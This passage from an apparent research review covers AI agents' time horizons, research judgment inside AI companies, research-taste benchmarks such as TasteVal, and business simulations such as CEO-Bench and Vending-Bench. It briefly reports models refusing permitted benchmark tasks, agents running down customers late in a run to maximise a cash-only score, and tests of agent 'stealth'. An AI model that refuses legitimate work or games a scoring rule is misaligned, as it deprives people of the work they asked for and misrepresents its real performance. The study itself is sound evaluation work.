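A logistic curve with *β* of about 1.22 matches Ord's model at success rates of both 50% and 80%, but the two differ greatly on long tasks. On a task ten times the agent's horizon, Ord's model predicts one success in about 1,000 attempts and the logistic curve predicts one in 18. Neither can be relied on to predict success on tasks much longer than those an agent has tried.

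METR's 80% horizons may also be too long, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they are overstated about tenfold. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. An agent that fails the hardest ones reaches an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks.

The method cannot measure a 99% horizon. METR points out that if a few faulty tasks limit the best possible score to 98%, every model's 99% horizon will come out as zero.

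Sinha and co-authors counted steps instead of minutes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

*n* = ln *s* / ln *q*

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 80% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
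| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The dead ends in Barak and Edelman's argument follow the same arithmetic. Sinha and co-authors added that progress can seem to be slowing when it isn't. Few people would notice an improvement from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark of single steps, because it is less than one percentage point, but it makes the achievable length of a task ten times greater.

One experiment used a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as it looked up one word after another. Larger models kept the total correct for more steps, even when smaller models were almost perfect on a single step. Models also became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before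 each answer.

Agents can recover from mistakes, which makes them less fragile than the formula implies. Suppose a week-long programming task takes 3,000 steps. An agent that couldn't recover would need to get about 99.98% of steps right to finish half the time. Agents much more likely make many mistakes and fix them after a test fails. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's early data seemed to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and he suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves. That would give people an advantage on long tasks, but few people had attempted the longest ones, and agents have improved enormously since then.

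People and agents can fix a mistake only after they notice it. When they write code, they see an error message within seconds, but a company that has chosen the wrong market may not find out for years.

Retrying also depends on having a test that can identify a success. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. GPT-5's results suggest the true figure is lower, because an agent fails some tasks on every attempt. A 50% success rate is still quite useful in programming, where an automated test can pick out the attempt that worked. Five plans for entering a market may well include a good one too, but the board has no test to identify it.

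### Extending the trend to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Growing the time horizon from 40 hours to 2,000 takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 20 months from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Months from 40 to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 20 | summer 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023, January 2026 revision) | 24 | late 2028 |
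| 7 months (March 2025 paper) | 40 | early 2030 |

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If METR's horizons were too long by the factor of 2.3 mentioned above, correcting them would delay the date by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. A return to the old seven-month doubling time would delay it by more than a year and a half.

It is harder to judge whether the pace will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to the same results. Steady exponential growth and growth that keeps accelerating fitted equally well but gave different dates for reaching a horizon of 125 years. The 95% range was June 2031 to October 2033 with steady growth and July 2028 to March 2032 with accelerating growth.

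The trend also comes from tasks that are unusually favorable to AI. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, subjects on which AI companies had deliberately trained their models. It warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the novelist and technology writer Naam (2026) writes that the tasks AI agents can finish on benchmarks are far longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own daily work.

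AI agents could still catch up quickly on work where they are further behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon 1,000 times shorter is about ten doublings behind, so if it also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the same length about three years later.

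The weak part of this reasoning is the assumption that AI agents will improve at strategy as fast as at other tasks. Without quick scores to train on, progress in strategy would depend mostly on how well skills transfer from shorter tasks.

### Whether a year-long project is a year-long task

METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as 1,000 one-hour tasks, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like finding and fixing faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

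Cotra doubts that there are many year-long tasks that can't be sensibly divided among several people. Nobody could sensibly divide an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. A day spent writing a small browser game is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from a written design and separate assignments, and companies nearly always split multi-year projects into milestones for different teams. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

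If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent wouldn't need a 2,000-hour time horizon to complete a 2,000-hour project. Cotra considers an extreme case, in which agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep careful records. Eighty hours is only one doubling from 40, though finishing such tasks consistently is a higher standard than finishing half of them.

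There was some evidence for this by March 2026. Agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but far beyond what you would expect from the agents' measured horizons. The tasks were also extremely well specified, since the agents could check their work against existing standards and programs.

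Cotra thinks the extreme case is probably wrong. Even well-organized projects go much better when everyone understands the larger purpose, and much of that understanding never gets into the written assignments. It might take two months to divide a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to finish it. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would.

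Dividing a project into tasks takes strategic judgment. Suppose a company wants to enter a market and divides the project into a demand study, a product, a price and a distribution network. Agents might do each task well, and software tests or early sales figures could reveal many of their mistakes. But somebody had to decide that the company should enter the market at all, and that it should build its own distribution network rather than license the product. If either decision was wrong, doing the tasks well would only help the company carry out the mistake faster.

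One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This would handle divisible projects better, since a year of work that 50 people can finish in a week would count as a week. But it would still measure how long the work takes. A team can decide within a week to build a factory, but adding people doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether anyone wants to buy what it makes.

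### Why the trend gives no date for good strategy

Suppose a thorough study of where to build a factory takes a skilled analyst 200 hours. Starting from 40 hours, agents would need 2.3 more doublings to handle a task of that length, which they would reach in the summer of 2027 at the current pace. That date is rough and assumes the study is as well specified as METR's tasks. If the factory then takes five years to build and its performance takes another five to judge, nobody will know until about 2037 whether the recommendation was right.

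Extending the horizon from 200 hours to 20,000, or ten working years, would not give an agent ten years of watching what customers and competitors do. The agent could do far more analysis before making its recommendation, and some of that analysis might improve the recommendation. Under METR's method, the factory decision is still a 200-hour task however long the company waits for the result.

If people were better strategists because AI agents lost track of a task after a few hours, that advantage would soon disappear as agents became able to finish longer tasks. Most strategic decisions take much less than a year of one person's work, and the tasks agents can finish are approaching the length of many of these decisions. Any lasting human advantage therefore has to come from making better choices.

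To measure that quality in METR's way, researchers would have to replace human working time with feedback delay on the horizontal axis. They would need many decisions with delays from a day to ten years, a fair standard of success for each, and a comparison with experienced people. Data for the short delays would be easy to collect, but a decision with a ten-year delay that an agent made in late 2026 could not be scored until late 2036. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have doubled about 33 times by then.

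## Research judgment and delegated work inside AI companies

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. Their research takes judgment to choose which ideas deserve months of effort and scarce computing power, and execution to write the code, start the training runs and read the results. Agents now do a large part of the coding and testing. Reports from inside the companies show how often they succeed, and a few recent experiments test whether they can also make good choices about which ideas to pursue.

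### How much agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed without human intervention 46% of the research tasks in October that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the figures.

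OpenAI had described how it measures success in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 report with the same main title that covered January to July. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Unlike METR, it did not time people on the same tasks. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

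Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible, but it removes most of the work that matters for strategy. If an agent proposed a new line of research in July, nobody could have known by August whether the proposal was good, so it would have counted as neither a success nor a failure. The success rates therefore describe real research work whose results are known quickly.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't predict this pattern. Engineers can test inference code fairly quickly by measuring its speed and whether its output is correct, yet agents did much worse on it than on checking training runs. A task that can be checked quickly is easier to train on, but it can still be hard.

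OpenAI found in September that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If the November report counts tasks the same way, its 13% for March would correspond to a success rate of more than 26% with human help. A researcher who intervened might only have supplied a missing password, but might also have exercised a little judgment by telling the agent that it was solving the wrong problem.

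### Why the figures are so far below METR's

Naam argues that these figures contradict the trend in METR's time horizons. He uses OpenAI's report and the data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in the companies' own work. For comparison, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the time horizons METR would be expected to find. His ratios imply the horizons in the first row below.

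| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in the company's own work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Expected METR horizon for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Expected METR horizon for the best models on September 1 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, while real work is messy even in computer science. He also argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend.

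OpenAI's October figures provide a rough check on Naam's estimate of 12 minutes. If METR's logistic curve passes through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, then *β* is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. At 50%, the agents' horizon inside OpenAI is about an eighteenth of the 40 hours METR found for the best recent models.

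Naam also notes, among other objections to his comparison, that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. He uses it to derive an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. Either of the curves in the previous section would then imply a 50% horizon of at least two working weeks, but METR's November update put recent models at about one working week, so the larger ratios are probably too high. Those ratios also compare the agents that OpenAI and Google staff were using with the best models from any company. Matching the models, as Naam does in the second row, makes the gap about four times smaller.

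Another objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or to use data it has no permission to open. Such requests have a large effect on an 80% horizon. The agent in the previous section's example had a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible at every length, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to about 7 minutes, although the agent is no worse, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 2.5 hours. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

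How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task OpenAI counts as two hours might take one of METR's testers a day. Agents are more like METR's testers, because much of what an experienced colleague knows about the project isn't in the request.

Anthropic may also be ahead of the other two companies. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of work, not a success rate, so it can't show how Anthropic's agents would do on OpenAI's measure. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed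 as OpenAI's, and until it does, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic is ahead.

People also change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose that researchers give an agent two kinds of three-hour task, one routine and one hard:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Hard tasks as a share of all tasks | 20% | 80% |
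| Overall success | 34% | 36% |

The agent has become much better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate has hardly moved. This would make progress look slower than it is, and could explain part of the widening gap that Naam describes. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. But progress can also look faster than it is if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect better delegation as well as better agents.

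These objections probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it. An agent that can finish a week-long task with clear instructions and an automatic test still fails at many requests from a busy colleague that take only an afternoon. Most of those requests involve no long-range strategy and are only a little less well specified, yet the agent's skill does not fully carry over to them. That is a reason to suspect that even less of it carries over to strategy.

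### What researchers still decide

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's September report. OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

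That share is weak evidence that people make the strategic decisions, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A decision to abandon one approach and put the company's computing power into another takes a paragraph, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small part of agents' output even if they made every such decision. OpenAI's direct statement that people make these choices is better evidence, but it describes how the company divides the work and doesn't establish that people make the choices better than agents would.

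According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning low-quality output. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

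Researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. In October, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at their daily peak. Someone managing that many agents spends more of the day assigning and checking work. This fits the idea that people move toward judgment as AI takes over execution, although that person may also spend much of the day fixing the agents' mistakes.

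Anthropic's figures point to a similar division of labor. Its supervised agents start from a prompt that a person wrote. In one of the company's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

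This speedup is compatible with people choosing every direction. If choosing takes a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, the project as a whole becomes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, a speedup of 1.9 would leave room for people to spend 53% of the original time on choosing. A speedup of 20 would leave them no more than 5%, so human direction would have to become very quick, or agents would have to take over part of it.

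According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If human judgment were about to become such a bottleneck, METR might have seen signs of it. But much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, along with the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely METR looked at the choice of research directions.

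### Agents as judges of research

Interviews and usage records can't separate an agent's judgment from a company's habits, so several groups have tested judgment directly. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

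Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgment because the designer has to work out which ability matters, whether a task measures it and how a model might cheat. A program can't check any of this. How much we can conclude from finding no useful designs depends on how many METR's staff reviewed. If they had rejected 20 out of 20, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, while 200 rejections out of 200 would make a rate above 1.5% unlikely. The result should also be compared with the rate for human designs, since experienced researchers probably discard many of their own ideas for evaluations.

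METR (2026) had already used the argument task in September, when Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments, was one of five tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. Such tests can cover questions that no experiment can settle quickly, but the answer they treat as correct is somebody's opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored each from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept only 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and tended to agree. Even on these pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude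 Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was clearly below the human level but not clearly better than chance. That is a poor result for a model that could already do long programming tasks. Choosing between proposals is close to what a research director does, and a bad choice can waste months of other people's work.

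But the model's score measures agreement with researchers, who might be wrong. Nobody carried out the projects to see which one in each of the 92 pairs turned out better. An AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Tests of this kind can therefore show that a model has not yet learned expert taste, but not that it has surpassed the experts.

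### Choosing experiments when results come quickly

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test published in October, avoids this problem by scoring actual results. It aims to measure "experimental taste", the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist attempts to mislead it. To separate judgment from programming skill, a Researcher described each experiment in general terms, and a Coder wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Coder was always the AI agent Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether it was working for a person or a model.

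Each Researcher could use one processor for up to 40 hours of computing, over at most 120 hours of real time. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

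The main score, called the multiplier, is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same result. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2 on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish it from the experts.

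The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models have improved more in how quickly they reach good results than in how good their best results are.

The models also had weaknesses in experimental method. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. An executive who credits every good quarter to the latest decision also fails to account for chance, and has far fewer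 results from which to discover the mistake.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used another model to check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas by comparing them with the published literature. None contained a new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a known method. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for a new idea to prove useful, so the result doesn't show whether AI or human experts are better at coming up with new ideas.

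The human standard was demanding in some respects, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. TasteVal therefore compared people with AI, which Barak and Edelman considered the wrong comparison for business. They would want to know whether an expert advised by Opus 5.5 does better than Opus 5.5 alone. TasteVal didn't test this, and the hurricane forecasts discussed earlier give us reason not to assume that the expert would add anything.

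An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including the Coder and the computing, and $9,123 with an expert. At these prices, a company that needed only this kind of judgment would have little reason to hire the expert. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, about two and a half times what a day of an expert's time cost in TasteVal. OpenAI still pays for the researcher as well, which suggests that its researchers contribute more than this kind of judgment.

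### Why the tests disagree

Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments, while recent models failed to design one useful evaluation for METR. The results are compatible because feedback arrives much sooner in the first task. In TasteVal, scoring a submission usually took less than ten minutes, so a Researcher with a wrong idea found out soon after the training run ended and could try something else. Someone designing an evaluation may need months to find out whether it measures anything worth knowing, because researchers first have to use it on several models and compare the scores with how those models behave in practice.

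TasteVal also supplied the problem. Each task stated what to improve and how to recognize an improvement, so the Researcher never had to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. A comparable task in a company would be finding the best price for a product, rather than deciding whether to make it at all. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they did not measure the ability to choose problems, and that their forecasts of progress would be too optimistic if that ability improves more slowly.

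One of their experiments comes closer to the second kind of decision. In four of the tasks, they hid the scoring method and told the Researcher only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts never attempted this version and had more information.

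The models almost always responded by building their own tests of progress, a modest version of the job METR gave them. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data for this, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. This more thoughtful approach suggests that agents are getting better at deciding what to measure.

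If hiding the score from the Researcher always halves the multiplier, it sets AI back by one doubling, or about three months of progress at the recent rate, so moderately vague goals would delay AI only briefly. But the models still received feedback on everything else, and Jaffe and Sherburn could score the outcome as soon as the run ended. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about decisions whose results take years to arrive.

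A difference in scoring, rather than delay, could also explain the disagreement. TasteVal scored models against measured results, whereas METR and Anthropic scored them against human opinion, and the models did well only against measured results. Perhaps people look better when other people are the judges. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the proposals in Anthropic's benchmark. If researchers have better judgment about slow questions, the proposals they preferred should turn out better when carried out than those the model preferred. If researchers merely share a taste, the two sets should do about equally well. Testing this would mean funding both proposals in many pairs and waiting for the results, which would be expensive but possible within a few years.

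Until then, the evidence that people are better at choosing research directions consists mostly of researchers' opinions of each other's choices and of the agents' choices. Those opinions deserve some weight, because METR's staff know which evaluations they need, and an evaluation that no one there wants to use has failed in practice, whatever its theoretical merits. But opinions are weaker evidence than measured results, and the one comparison that used measured results favored the model.

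### From research to business strategy

Some business decisions resemble the tasks in TasteVal. A company testing prices or two versions of a web page has a clear goal, gets results within days and can try again. An agent that chooses experiments more efficiently than an expert should be useful there, and a company that relies on frequent small trials might delegate much of this work before agents master longer-term decisions.

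Entering a market or building a factory has few of these features. A company can run small studies first, as an AI company does when it tries an idea on a small model before paying for a large one. The small model takes days to train and often behaves enough like the large one to be informative. But a retailer learns much less from a pilot store about how a competitor will respond to a hundred stores, and Intel could not have built a cheap version of a chip plant in 2022 to find out what demand would be in 2030.

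Choosing research directions probably lies between the two. AI companies release models several times a year, so they learn within months whether some of their choices of training methods worked. If agents improve faster at research strategy than at business strategy, this shorter delay is a likely reason. Their success at research strategy would then be only partial evidence about how well they would do at business strategy.

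TasteVal's tasks also involved no rivals and required no coordination with other agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. These findings concern agents inside AI companies in early 2026, and the best agents have improved a great deal since. Still, the findings suggest that competition is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if the results of a decision arrived quickly.

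## Businesses run by AI agents, in simulation and in shops

Running a business involves difficulties that tests of research judgment mostly leave out. Rivals respond, customers leave without giving a reason, and money goes out long before any comes back. Researchers have tested AI agents by putting them in charge of simulated companies. These simulations include only the problems that somebody programmed, so a few groups have also given agents real shops and real money.

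### The rules of CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. In each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools as often as it likes. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for servers and product development, and negotiates with large customers. It can also write programs to search the company's records.

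The customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and tastes. A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for its price, and cancels on a billing day if no plan is still good enough. The agent never sees what customers think of the product or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and complaints on simulated social media.

Customers also change their minds slowly. Each day the simulator updates a customer's satisfaction *S* by the rule

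*S_t* = *λ* · *S_(t−1)* + (1 − *λ*) · *s_t*

where *s_t* is how far that day's quality exceeds what the customer expects for the price, and *λ* sets how much weight the past has. If *λ* were 0.9, a lasting improvement would have 52% of its effect after a week and 96% after a month. The company pays for the improvement at once, so an agent that watches only this week's cash will conclude that quality is a waste of money.

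Reputation makes the delay matter more. The simulator multiplies the expected number of new prospects by the company's reputation, so if its reputation falls by half, the same advertising brings in half as many prospects. Competitors occasionally launch better products, which raises customers' expectations. They also copy NovaMind, so a launch can cancel 20% to 50% of its accumulated general improvements. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy.

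A run involves a great many steps, but its feedback delays are short for strategic work. The effects of most decisions appear within weeks of simulated time, and none can take longer than 500 days to appear.

### Scores, and a simple program that did better

Sixteen models ran the company three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than their starting $1 million.

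| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Judging models by their best run overstates how well the less reliable ones perform. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. A real owner gets only one run and would care about the two failures at least as much as the success. Fable 5 also had help from Opus 4.8, which sometimes took over when Fable 5 refused requests in the June runs, according to the project's website, *CEO-Bench* (2026).

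The rule-based program uses no AI model. It sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and targets one group of customers. Every day it spends $6,000 improving the product for that group, $200 on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It adjusts its server capacity once a week and stops the optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates. With no income, and not counting servers and support, it could spend at this rate for about four months before its cash fell to $100,000.

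This program had two advantages over the agents. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed as the models (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) and reported the best one. The program also used a table to look up which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the agents had to discover. A version chosen in advance, without that table, would probably have earned less and might not have beaten Fable 5.

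Even so, the rigid plan did strikingly well against agents that could study the market every week. Barak and Edelman had argued that a simple rule is often about as good as sophisticated analysis when the future is hard to predict, and here the simple rule did better. But people who knew how the simulator worked wrote the rule, so its success shows that a good simple strategy existed, not that a newcomer would have found it.

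The $2.2 billion ceiling is even further from a score anyone could expect. It assumes that the company sells to all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept and keeps nearly all of them. After $2.2 billion in costs, that leaves about $4.5 billion, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu multiplied by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers. The plan requires spending $40,000 a day on general development alone and starting every kind of research project on the first day. The calculation leaves out the fact that a company with $1 million would run out of cash within weeks. The researchers present the ceiling as a rough measure of headroom, not as a workable strategy.

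Mid-2026 models ran the simulated company in CEO-Bench badly compared with what was possible, but CEO-Bench reports no human scores, so it can't show that people would run the company better. An experienced executive with no knowledge of the simulator might also go bankrupt by day 190.

### Why the agents lost money

The better agents learned more about their market. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more than 20% of their advertising into the best channel, while three weaker models put in less than 20%, the share that guessing would give. The two stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately, and their notes contained more contingency plans, which the researchers measured by counting the word "if". These measures are sensible, but the comparison covers only five models. Stronger models do most things better, so it is hard to tell which weakness cost the others money.

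Their spending on development is more informative. Fable 5 directed 88% of it at particular customer groups, Opus 4.8 51% and Grok 4.20 only 11%. The rule-based program's share works out at 97%. Because competitors copy general improvements faster, a company that spends on them is partly paying to raise its customers' expectations. The agents that did well seem to have taken this into account, or at least acted as if they had.

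Agents could also fail by being too cautious. Opus 4.7 cut spending early and repeatedly chose to wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with $71,000. Fable 5 paid for customers and development, and its best run fell to about $626,000 by day 30, by which point a nervous board might have stopped it. That run later grew to $12.6 million.

The task became much easier when the researchers removed the competitor from a version run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits METR's finding that agents were weaker when they had to anticipate an adversary, although the adversary here is a formula that copies a share of whatever the company has built.

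Every model the researchers tested also lost money in a 50-day version of the simulation, so length was not the only problem. They conclude that agents are weak even at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal. That may be right, but 50 days leaves little time for an investment to pay off, and Fable 5's most successful company also had far less cash on day 30 than it started with.

The software around the model also affected the results. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's own harness wiped the agent's working memory at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes it had written. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less inside Claude Code and Codex, their developers' coding tools, because they took far fewer actions per simulated day. The researchers suspect the cause was instructions written for software engineering. Some of what looks like poor strategic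 judgment may therefore result from a mismatch between the model and its tools.

CEO-Bench's scoring rule also rewards some behavior that would be strange in a real company. Only cash on day 500 counts, so it makes sense to stop investing near the end and let customers go. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run, so neither company's future would be worth anything to a buyer. An executive who has to leave behind a business that can survive faces a harder problem.

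*YC-Bench* (He, Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, in which the agent runs a startup for a year. It adds dishonest clients and a growing payroll, so an agent that accepts the wrong contract has to pay its staff while the client causes trouble. Each of 12 models played three random versions of the year, so a lucky market is less likely to distort the results than in CEO-Bench, which used a single seed. No people played, so the test doesn't measure human performance either.

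### A vending machine for a year

The longest record of agents in business comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. According to IntuitionLabs, it wants to prepare for a future in which AI runs whole organizations without people. Its first simulation gave an agent a vending machine to stock and price. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that even the best models failed in some runs. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point where a model's memory filled up, so memory limits probably weren't the cause.

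The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and pays a location fee of $2 a day. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Feedback arrives much faster than in CEO-Bench, because the agent can see within a week whether a product sells.

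| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

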